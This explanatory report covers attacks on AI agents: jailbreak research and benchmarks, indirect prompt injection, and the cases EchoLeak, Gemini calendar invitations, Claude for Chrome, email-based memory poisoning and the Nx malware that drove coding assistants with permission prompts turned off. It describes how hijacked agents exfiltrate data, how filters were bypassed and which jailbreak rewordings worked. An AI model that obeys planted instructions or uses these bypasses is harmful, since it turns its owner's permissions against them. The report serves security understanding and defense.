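# Cyberattacks on and through AI agents, and how they differ from jailbreaks

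## What a jailbreak is, and what changes when a model can act

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or told it to refuse. Between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and about 2024, most research on attacks against language models dealt with jailbreaks. Companies have since connected the same models to mailboxes, web browsers, company files and the command lines of computers. This makes another kind of attack possible, in which an outsider turns someone's AI system against its owner or uses an AI system to break into other systems.

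These attacks involve agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or reaches some limit. A tool is a function the agent can call. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists web browsing, running code, file access, mail, payments and messages to other agents among the common tools. The model produces only text. When that text has the form of a tool call, ordinary software around the model executes the call and returns the result as more text. How much a call can do depends on the agent's permissions, meaning what its account or software settings allow it to read, change or send. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, compares an agent to a new employee, whom a sensible firm would not give access to all its data.

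### The jailbreak years

Security researchers begin with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines one for jailbreaks. The attacker takes a prompt P that asks for behaviour the model's developer has restricted, submits a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. The attacker works through a chat window and cannot see the model's internals or training data. They cannot change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the conversation history, but they can use earlier replies to adjust later attempts. The researchers labelled each result as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not score accuracy, so a model that gave confident but wrong advice on a crime still failed the test. Attacks they designed against GPT-4 and Claude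 v1.3 succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts they evaluated.

Most people in those years encountered jailbreaks as role play. The user invented a character or scenario to which the model's rules supposedly did not apply, then made the request within that fiction. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Of the 803 accounts that contributed, most did so only once, but 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. The team then tested the prompts on six models, using questions from a wide range of 13 forbidden areas. Five prompts reached an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, of 0.95 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The six models complied most often with questions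 about political lobbying, followed by legal opinions. An update to ChatGPT in November 2023 reduced the success rate to below 0.1 for about 71% of the prompts, but lightly reworded versions of the most effective ones worked again.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, replaced handwritten jailbreaks with a computer search. Their program looked for a string of characters that made a refusal unlikely when added to the end of a harmful request. They ran the search on small open models whose internals they could inspect, then tried the strings on commercial models. Success rates reached 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. The attack was far more technical than role play, but the attacker was still a user who controlled only the text he typed.

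By 2024 there were so many methods, each with its own way of counting, that nobody could rank them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that one unstandardised setting, the length of the reply that testers generated, could shift success rates by up to 30%. Their remedy was a common test with 510 harmful behaviours, which they drew up with the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide. For a behaviour *y*, an attack method *g* writes *N* test inputs, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The target model *f* replies to each, and a classifier *c* gives the reply a 1 if it exhibits the behaviour and a 0 if it does not:

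$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

In a test of 18 attack methods and 33 models, no attack or defence worked uniformly well, and larger models were no more robust than small ones. The test rewards "robust refusal". Its threat model covers only text, since the classifier that scores the model receives just a reply and a description of a behaviour. The score leaves out whose account the model was using and what changed in the world afterwards, which matters little for a chatbot without tools.

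Resistance to jailbreaks has improved a great deal since, though very unevenly. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four leading models and estimated what an attacker with its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either model this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and an expert would do better. Among newer models, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against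 Gemini 4 Neon, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro is much easier to jailbreak. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) got compliant answers to 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and to as many as 99.4% with a jailbreak. Jailbreaks also still have political consequences. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

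### Instructions and data in one sequence

That progress concerns requests that a model should refuse no matter who makes them. Agents face a different problem, which comes from how a model receives its input. Before each step, the application assembles a single text containing the developer's system prompt, the user's request, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned, such as a web page or the body of an email. Software cuts this text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes a likely next token from all of them together. As Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". Special markers show where one part ends and another begins, but they are tokens in the same sequence.

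In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname, and a carelessly built website runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the surname apart so that the database engine never executes the surname. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C points out that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to give the system prompt priority, mark fetched text as data or scan it for suspicious phrases. These measures make a stray instruction less likely to take effect, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and David C thinks it quite possible that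 there will never be a complete fix. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), calls the failure "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as a root cause of several families of attack.

Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting instructions in the text a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application himself, for example to make a company's customer-service bot drop its assigned task or reveal its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, he puts them into content the application will fetch or process, and the person using the application becomes the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve him for interview.

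Writers disagree on where jailbreaks end and prompt injection begins. Shen and colleagues list prompt injection among jailbreak techniques, while Dehghantanha classifies jailbreaks as a form of direct prompt injection. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, insists that the two are separate problems, because developers who confuse them conclude that the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer, which is the model vendor's problem and not theirs. This report follows Willison in separating them, because the two terms classify attacks by different criteria. A jailbreak gets a model to do something it should refuse to do for anyone, whereas prompt injection is defined by where the instruction came from. A single piece of text can be both, but an injected instruction can also be harmless in content, in which case a model's refusal of harmful requests doesn't help.

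### One planted sentence, two readers

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to summarize a hotel's web page, and somebody has put a sentence on that page that is hidden from human visitors. The sentence is an instruction for AI systems to find the reader's latest bank statement and email it to a stranger's address.

She first pastes the page into a chatbot that has no tools. The sentence becomes part of the token sequence, and the model may well ignore it. If the model follows it, it writes an odd paragraph in the summary or falsely reports that it has sent the statement. It can't actually send the statement because no mailbox is connected. A cleverer attacker could have worded the sentence to get a fraudulent link into the summary, but he would still need her to click it.

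Next she gives the same request to an assistant that can open web pages, search her mail and send messages. The model outputs a call to fetch the page, and the software around it fetches the page and adds the text, including the hidden sentence, to the sequence. If the model follows that sentence, it next outputs a call to search her mailbox. The software runs the search, because she has given the assistant permission, and adds the statement to the sequence. The model then outputs a call to email the statement to the stranger's address, and the software sends the message from her account. Finally, the model writes the summary she wanted, which may be all she sees.

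Exfiltration is the security term for moving data to a place where the attacker can read it. The assistant in this story is a hijacked agent, which means it carries out an outsider's instructions with its owner's permissions. The model may be no weaker than the chatbot, and the sentence is the same. No step looks like a forbidden answer. People often ask assistants to find a document and forward it, so a developer cannot simply train the model to refuse. The action is wrong because of who asked for it, and the token sequence doesn't reliably record who that was.

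In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They observed that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching web pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and keeping notes, and fed it prepared content so that no real system was at risk. In one demonstration, a planted message got the assistant to forward the same message to the user's contacts. In another, the assistant copied part of the attack into its notes, and the attack took effect again when the assistant reread them in a new session. This is a simple case of persistence, in which an attack remains effective after the first session ends. Planted text could also make the assistant fetch new instructions from a simulated attacker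 server. The team compared such prompts to malware, and Brodt, Feldman, Schneier and Nassi later developed that comparison into a seven-stage model of attacks.

Greshake and colleagues also tested real products. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and text hidden on that page could make it try to coax out the user's real name and steer them to a link. The hidden text stated only the goal, and the model worked out how to persuade the user. At the time, Bing Chat ended a session when the user typed in a known jailbreak, but such a prompt still worked when it arrived through a web page. Injections also worked on GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, but they depended heavily on context and were much less effective inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible but did not report success rates, which later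 experiments measured.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

In computer security, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority is called a "confused deputy", an idea that Xu and colleagues trace to a 1988 article by Hardy. The stranger in the example could not open the woman's mailbox himself, but he could reach it by getting her assistant to act for him. According to Xu and colleagues, once a model has tools, manipulated prompts cause incorrect actions instead of incorrect text, and the damage grows when an agent has wider or longer-lasting permissions than its task requires.

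Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner can reduce the risk without ever removing it. His rule for estimating the damage is to assume the attacker can use the agent's tools directly and consider the worst that could happen. By that rule, a hard-to-fool assistant with a company's whole archive and an outgoing mail account is a much more serious worry than an easily fooled summariser with no tools.

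Willison warns users to avoid the "lethal trifecta", a combination of three features that exposes an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The woman's assistant had all three. Email alone can provide them, because a mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and it can send messages. Loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link can also carry stolen text to whoever runs the server. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated this kind of theft between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left, while the model remained as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as before. That fix isn't available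 to users who combine tools from several vendors themselves, because no single vendor controls the whole system.

The trifecta covers data theft but not other harm. Dehghantanha describes a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A programmer asks it to set up a popular project, and the project's description page contains an instruction, aimed at AI systems, to download and run a hostile program. If the assistant complies, the attacker's code runs on the programmer's machine, even if the assistant had no access to private data beforehand.

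Set beside the older threat model, the new one differs on every line:

| | Jailbreak of a chatbot, 2022 to 2024 | Indirect prompt injection against an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | An outsider who can get text in front of the agent |
| Victim | Third parties whom the answer helps to harm; the developer's reputation | The user, or the organisation that runs the agent |
| Entry point | The chat window | An email, web page, document, code repository or other tool result |
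| Harm | A forbidden answer | An action with the owner's permissions: theft, deletion, running hostile code |
| Measure of success | Share of attempts that draw the forbidden answer | Share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task |
| Defence | Refusal training and filters on what goes in and out | Narrow permissions and checks by software outside the model, besides training |

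### Target, delivery mechanism, attacker

The right-hand column of the table describes an agent as the target of an attack. An agent can also play two other roles. One is delivery mechanism, when the attack reaches other people through it. For example, the mock assistant forwarded a planted message to its user's contacts, and any contact with a similar assistant could have been attacked the same way. The owner of such an agent may lose little, while people he has never met bear the rest of the losses, so he has less reason to notice the attack or pay for protection. An agent can also be both target and delivery mechanism within a few minutes, if an attacker steals from its owner and then uses it to reach other people.

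The agent is the attacker when it plans and runs the operation itself, looking for weak points in other people's systems, trying them and deciding what to do next. Cisco Talos writes that malicious actors already use agents. It expects them to move from agents that prepare and test attacks on request to agents that pursue an assigned goal inside a victim's network. Such an agent usually belongs to the person behind the attack, so nobody has to hijack it. But if that person relies on a commercial model, they need a jailbreak, because its developer has trained it to refuse such requests.

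## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft's assistant leak company data

In January 2025, researchers at the AI company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a firm's internal data by sending one email to an employee who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant for Outlook, Teams and its other office programs, and it can answer questions using any email or file the employee has permission to read. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft privately. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft started repairs in the spring, finished them on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim released its research. Customers did not have to install anything.

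The public catalogue of software flaws lists EchoLeak as CVE-2025-32711. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both entries describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network without an account or any action by the victim. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer.

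### How the data got out

The attacker needed only an employee's email address and a message that the spam filter would let through, not malware or access to the company's systems. The message looked like business correspondence but contained an instruction that Copilot might follow.

The email had no effect when it arrived. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. When the employee later asked about, say, the progress of a project, the search could return the outsider's email along with internal reports. The model then received her question, the confidential material and the attacker's instruction as one sequence of tokens.

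If the model followed the instruction, it picked out the most sensitive details in that sequence and put them in the web address of an image in its answer. Programs that display such answers load images automatically, so the employee's software sent a request to that address, with the stolen details in it, to the attacker's server. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it as a source. The employee saw an answer to her question with, at most, a broken image in it.

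Unlike the assistant in the hotel example, Copilot had no tool for sending mail, but the data could still get out. So you can't tell from a list of an agent's tools alone whether it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

Microsoft had three safeguards against this kind of attack. A classifier screened incoming content and caught instructions plainly addressed to an AI system, but the researchers' email read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some ways of writing them. A browser rule allowed images to load only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere on request, and the researchers used it as a relay. The safeguards did make the attack harder. If the browser rule had held, the employee would have had to click a link before any data left. But they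 checked only the form of a text or an address and could not determine whether the employee wanted her data to go to a stranger.

In Aim's own report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) calls the technique an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside an organisation leads a model to use data from inside it. Ravia expects the same weakness in other assistants that retrieve documents. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping email from external senders apart from internal documents in the model's input, and they report that Microsoft's patches added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's work. Excluding those messages makes Copilot less useful when an employee is asking about a customer's email.

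### No click and no forbidden request

Security researchers call an attack zero-click when the victim does not have to do anything to help it, such as opening an attachment or following a link. EchoLeak did not require a click, unlike an earlier Copilot flaw described in *Trust No AI* (2024). In the earlier attack, a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using characters the user could not see. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft learned of that flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July. EchoLeak still required the employee to ask Copilot a question, so "zero-click" is a slight exaggeration, but someone who has an assistant can be expected to use it.

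The attack also didn't require Copilot to do anything a model would normally refuse. Copilot's job is to find project files, summarise them and include links and images in its answers, and the planted instruction involved only these tasks. A jailbreak test such as HarmBench would have recorded no harmful behaviour.

Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in real use. Willison (2025), writing on the day of the disclosure, called it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in other products. Willison's description is more accurate, because the earlier demonstrations also worked on released products and nobody is known to have used EchoLeak outside research. EchoLeak was new in that it got past several working defences in a major office product without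 the user clicking anything.

Researchers soon found a similar flaw, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that gathers material from many sources to answer a question. Hidden text in an email could make it search a connected Gmail account and send the results to an attacker's web address. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the web request could come from the service's own servers, so neither the user's browser nor the employer's monitoring software would necessarily record it. There is no public evidence of victims here either, but that is only weak evidence that there were none, because such a theft might leave no trace on the victim's side.

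### Calendar invitations and a boiler

EchoLeak concerned documents. Two months later, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) extended the same kind of attack to phones and household devices. The researchers planted instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, the subject lines of emails and the names of shared files. They targeted Google's Gemini assistants on the web and on phones, and Google Assistant. The attacker needed only the victim's email address, though the victim's calendar settings determined whether an invitation from a stranger appeared automatically. The team ran the experiments on its own accounts and devices.

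The attack began when the user asked about upcoming events. In Gemini, a coordinating model planned each task and passed parts of it to specialised agents for calendars, email or home devices. Google let only the coordinator start other agents and kept each agent's working text separate. But the calendar agent still had to report the titles of the user's meetings to the coordinator, and that report included the planted instruction. The instruction was to wait for an everyday remark such as "thanks" and then act. When the user thanked the assistant for reading out her schedule, the coordinator called the home agent to open a window.

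In the same way, the researchers switched on a boiler and lights. On Android phones, the assistant could also open other applications, and the team got it to start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video and to open a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. In another test, the assistant sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server. The study describes 14 attack scenarios, but not all are new experiments. One, planting false information in Gemini's long-term memory, comes from someone else's earlier demonstration. The study presents another, a self-spreading email, as something attackers could build on the team's method for stealing mail.

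To rate the threats, Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard from the car industry. They scored each attack's impact by its worst effect on the victim's money, daily life, safety or privacy. For likelihood, they gave 0 to 3 points on each of six factors and took the average. Most of the attacks needed standard equipment (3), the skills of a computer science graduate (2), no special moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a common action by the user (2):

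$$\text{likelihood}=\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6}=2.5$$

A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Combining the two scores, the team rated four threats critical (opening the windows, streaming video, stealing emails and the self-spreading email). It rated two others very high, four high, three medium and one low. The study reports that 73% of the threats were high or worse, but its list has 10 out of 14, or 71%.

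"Very likely" here means that an attack is easy to prepare and trigger. The score leaves out how often attempts succeed and how many people try, so it doesn't measure a Gemini user's chance of becoming a victim. The study's forecast for a better-defended Gemini also needs caution, because the team based it on assumptions and did not test whether the safeguards would hold. The researchers assumed that an attacker facing five recommended safeguards would need far more skill, equipment and time, which cut the likelihood score to about 1.17. Anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely", and no threat then rated above medium. One more point on a single factor would have raised the score to 1.33 and put most of the worst threats back at high.

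The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to prepare defences. In June Google reported that it had added more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better detection of planted instructions, and that all users had these before the study came out. Google's statement described the techniques as "theoretical", although the team had recorded the attacks on video. Nassi and colleagues call the attacks "1/2-click" because they depend on something the user already does several times a day.

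### Four findings in July 2026

A year later, *AI agent security*, an article for The Next Web (Constantin, 2026), gathered four findings published within about ten days in July 2026 and attributed them to one shared flaw. The cases have less in common than that suggests, and one is not an attack.

The best documented case concerns Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read and act on websites where the user is signed in. In April the security company LayerX had reported a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. The extension trusted any program running on Anthropic's claude.ai page, so another extension in the same browser could give Claude orders. Anthropic responded by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Manifold Security then found that another extension could still start those tasks by faking a mouse click (The Hacker News, 2026). Three of the tasks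 read the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. By default, the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 in that mode. It rated the flaw 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking", which runs the task without approval.

Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold says the fix takes one line of code. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) quotes Manifold's complaint that after eight further releases "the bypass is still six lines of JavaScript". The Hacker News unpacked the current version and found the flaw still there, with no patch as of 14 July.

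Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, but the label fits poorly because the attacker writes none of the text that Claude reads. Anthropic wrote the prompts for all nine tasks, and the attacker only fakes the user's decision to start one. The flaw works the same way whichever Claude model the user selects. It is an ordinary confused deputy, which programmers can repair completely, unlike the weakness behind EchoLeak. The attack is also much harder to set up than EchoLeak, because the victim must already have installed a malicious extension rather than just received an email.

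The finding about memory is closer to EchoLeak and in one respect worse. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied personal agents that keep notes about their users between sessions. A single email had to make the agent save a false fact or preference, keep its reply from revealing this, and change its behaviour in a later session. Because the attacker had one attempt and received no feedback, the team trained a model to write such emails by practising on a copy of a typical agent. They then tested it on 56 new cases using a real mail server. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, running on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Sonnet 4.6.

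Those rates come from cases the researchers designed themselves, and they are for a trained attack program rather than a casual attacker. But the set-up removes the small role that EchoLeak left to the victim. Agents like OpenClaw can check the inbox on a schedule, so an email can alter the agent's memory while its owner is asleep. The owner would have to inspect the saved notes to notice, and Zhang and colleagues assume that few people do.

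Constantin's third case, from the code-security company Semgrep, involves a poisoned model, meaning one that somebody has tampered with before its users receive it. The attack doesn't have to arrive through an email or web page, because it is already in the model.

Connectors link an assistant to outside services such as Slack or Dropbox. The security company PromptArmor tracked the connectors available for Claude and ChatGPT for six weeks. Its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 931 of 2,517 connectors changed in that time, rarely with notice to the organisations using them. The Dropbox connector went from 8 tools to 24, and the number of tools that could alter files or other content rose from 3 to 10. In total, 21 connectors that could previously only read gained the ability to create, edit or delete. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this problem, and a new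 tool is usually just a new feature. Still, a company that approved a connector because it could only read may later have one that can send messages, which a planted instruction could use to leak data by a route nobody assessed.

At the Black Hat security conference in the summer of 2026, researchers presented PleaseFix, a group of zero-click flaws in five browsers with built-in agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, a user of Claude in Chrome only had to ask for a summary of her inbox for a planted email to make the agent send out her Gmail messages, share her Google Drive and take over her Slack, X and Claude accounts. EchoLeak could expose only what Copilot had retrieved for one answer, whereas a single email to the browser agent could reach every account where its user was signed in. The Alliance points out that a company's web filter would let that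 email through because it is harmless to a human reader.

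## The Nx attack: malware that gave orders to its victims' coding assistants

EchoLeak and the calendar attack on Gemini have no reported victims, but in August 2025 thieves stole credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) from more than 1,700 programmers through malicious copies of Nx, a free tool for building and testing large JavaScript projects. Most of the malware was ordinary code that copied credentials from the victim's machine. The unusual part looked for an AI coding assistant, started it and gave it written instructions to find sensitive files. *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025) and *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package Security* (Snyk, 2025) both describe this as one of the first known cases of malware using its victims' own assistants. The incident is called s1ngularity after the name of the repositories where the stolen data appeared.

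This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches many victims by corrupting software they already trust and install. Programmers get Nx from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, reports about six million installations a week. Anyone with the project's publishing token could release a new version under its name.

### How the attacker got the publishing token

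On 21 August the Nx project added an automatic check to its code repository on GitHub, the website where many software projects keep their code. The check examined the title of each pull request, a proposed change that any outsider can submit, by inserting the title into a command. If the title itself contained a command, the computer ran that too. Snyk reports an estimate that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the check. If so, an AI assistant also helped create the vulnerability the attacker used, though nobody had hijacked that assistant, and people make the same mistake.

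Security researcher Adnan Khan publicly pointed out the flaw about six hours after it appeared, according to *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* (McCarty, 2025). The Nx team removed the check from the main branch the next day, but it remained in older branches, and the team believes the attacker aimed the pull request at one of those.

The team had also reasoned that the check could not expose credentials because it had no access to them. But GitHub ran the check with permission to change the repository, partly because Nx had kept an old default setting. On 24 August the attacker submitted a pull request with commands in its title. These commands started the separate program that publishes Nx, using an altered script that sent the npm token to an outside address.

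This part of the attack did not need a language model. It was similar to SQL injection, and programmers know how to prevent it. The later attack on the coding assistant Cline also began with a planted title, but in that case a language model processed the title.

Starting at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, the attacker released 19 malicious versions of eight packages in about two hours. None had provenance, a signed record of where a package comes from, but npm installs packages without it. A user raised the alarm at 00:30, and the attacker published two more versions seven minutes later.

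Published accounts differ on whether the malicious versions were available for four hours or for five hours and twenty minutes. Kurmi's timeline explains the difference, since npm removed the bad versions of the main package at 02:44 and an Nx owner revoked the compromised account's access at 03:52. Two little-used packages stayed up until 10:20 UTC, nearly twelve hours after release, according to Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, a copy of the project's security advisory.

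### What the thieves took

The malware ran as soon as npm installed the package, on Macs and Linux machines but not on Windows. Some victims got the package without choosing to install anything, because Nx Console, an extension for the code editor VS Code, fetched the latest version of Nx to check its version number. For them, opening the editor during those hours was enough to install the malware.

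Ordinary code in the malware copied the machine's environment variables (settings that often contain passwords), its npm credentials and the programmer's GitHub token. It used the token to create a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the lightly encoded data there. The attacker didn't need their own server, but anyone else who found the repositories could also copy the data. The malware also added a shutdown command to the files that run whenever a user opens a terminal window.

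Two security companies, Wiz and GitGuardian, counted the losses. Their figures differ partly because the theft had several phases.

| Phase | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 August: the malware uploads stolen data | More than 1,700 users; more than 2,000 verified credentials | 1,079 repositories containing credentials; 2,349 distinct credentials, about half still valid |
| From 28 August: intruders use stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public | At least 480 accounts, two thirds of them organisations; more than 6,700 repositories | 10,767 repositories; 82,901 credentials, 11,168 of them valid |
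| From 31 August: two compromised accounts publish one organisation's code | More than 500 repositories | No figure |

For the first phase, Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* counts users, whereas GitGuardian (2025) counts repositories that appeared in roughly the first fifteen hours. The malware could run more than once, so a user could have more than one repository, and GitGuardian's summary is only approximately right to call its 1,079 repositories "compromised developer systems". For the second phase, Wiz gives minimums, so its 6,700 repositories don't contradict GitGuardian's 10,767, but neither company explains so large a gap. The largest figure in circulation, 82,901 credentials, counts those GitGuardian found in repositories that intruders exposed later, not those the malware itself collected.

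The second phase was possible because so few victims cancelled their tokens. GitHub took down the repositories with the stolen data on 27 August. More than 24 hours later, almost 90% of the GitHub tokens in them still worked, and almost 80% still worked on the evening of the 29th. By the evening of the 30th, GitHub had cancelled most of the tokens itself, and about 5% remained valid. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations whose data it had found, and the vast majority did not know the attack had affected them.

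### Orders in plain English

The malware checked for three command-line coding assistants: Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. Each can read files and run commands on the programmer's computer, and normally asks permission before certain actions. Each also has a setting that turns off these permission requests so it can work unattended. The malware started every assistant it found with that setting on and gave it a one-paragraph prompt in English.

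The paragraph told the assistant to search the disk and save a list of file locations. Ordinary code then opened each file on the list and added its contents to the upload. The assistant never had to send anything, and most versions of the paragraph told it either not to open the files or to open them only to check that they were text.

The malware hijacked these assistants by running under the programmer's account and opening a new session. The assistant therefore received the paragraph as an ordinary request from its user, rather than as instructions planted in an email or web page. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would have classed it as an instruction. The only remaining defenses were the model's training to refuse harmful requests and any limits its software still imposed. Like someone writing a jailbreak, the attacker had to get the model to comply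 with a request it was trained to refuse.

Wiz examined data from more than a thousand victims to see how often the method worked. About half had at least one of the assistants. Most of those had Claude, about 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. Many assistants could not run because the account had no credit, its login had expired or failed, or the setting that turns off permission prompts needed approval first. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its sessions. Gemini refused less often, but in almost a quarter of cases its software kept it inside the current project folder. In many other cases the assistant searched only the folder where Nx was installed, and the malware uploaded 14 or 15 harmless Nx files.

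Overall, Wiz found that the assistants led to a successful upload in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian's figures are lower. It found an assistant on 33% of the machines. The malware tried to use one on 366 machines and got the list of files on 95, which is 26% of the attempts and about 9% of the 1,079 cases in the sample. GitGuardian attributes many of the failures to refusals, which it calls a possibly unintentional but valuable security control. Wiz's breakdown suggests that faulty set-ups and searches in the wrong place mattered at least as much.

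### Four wordings in two hours

The attacker kept rewriting the paragraph during the attack. McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, compared 11 of the 19 malicious versions and found four wordings. He then ran each one on an isolated Mac, using Claude and Gemini with their permission prompts turned off.

| What the wording asked for, and when it first appeared (UTC) | Gemini success rate | Claude success rate |
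|---|---|---|
| Find cryptocurrency wallets, keys and other named sensitive files (26 August, 22:31) | 100% | 0% |
| Act as an authorised security tester and list text files (23:54) | 50% | 100% |
| Act as a file-search agent and list text and configuration files (27 August, 00:17) | 0% | 20% |
| Do the same, but leave out source code (00:37) | 50% | 50% |

The attacker's first wording stated its purpose openly, and Claude refused it every time. Later wordings hid the purpose. Pretending to be a security tester is an old jailbreak trick, and it worked on Claude in McCarty's test. But leaving out wallets and keys also gave Claude less information about what to look for. It returned a list of 181,071 files, nearly all of which would have been useless to a thief, while with the last wording it found 89.

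McCarty's percentages come from few runs. He reports 50% for Gemini on the last wording, but describes five repeat runs in which it created the list twice. He also started the assistants in an empty folder, and Gemini sometimes searched only there and found nothing. McCarty acknowledges that a victim with a real project open would have had files there to steal. His result for the second wording also conflicts with Wiz's data from the real attack. According to Wiz, the mention of penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) led to refusals on victims' machines. Wiz did not publish refusal rates for each wording, so it is unclear whether the change helped the attacker.

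McCarty concludes that the attacker was testing in public. A trial run would have shown that the third wording failed on Gemini and mostly failed on Claude.

### What the assistants added

The assistants contributed few of the stolen credentials. The malware uploaded more than 20,000 files that an assistant had listed, and Wiz found fewer than 100 unique valid credentials in them, compared with over 2,000 from the first phase as a whole. Most were for AI services and cloud platforms. Wiz saw no successful theft of cryptocurrency, although wallets were first on the attacker's list. Ordinary code requested GitHub tokens from GitHub's command-line program, and those tokens opened thousands of private repositories.

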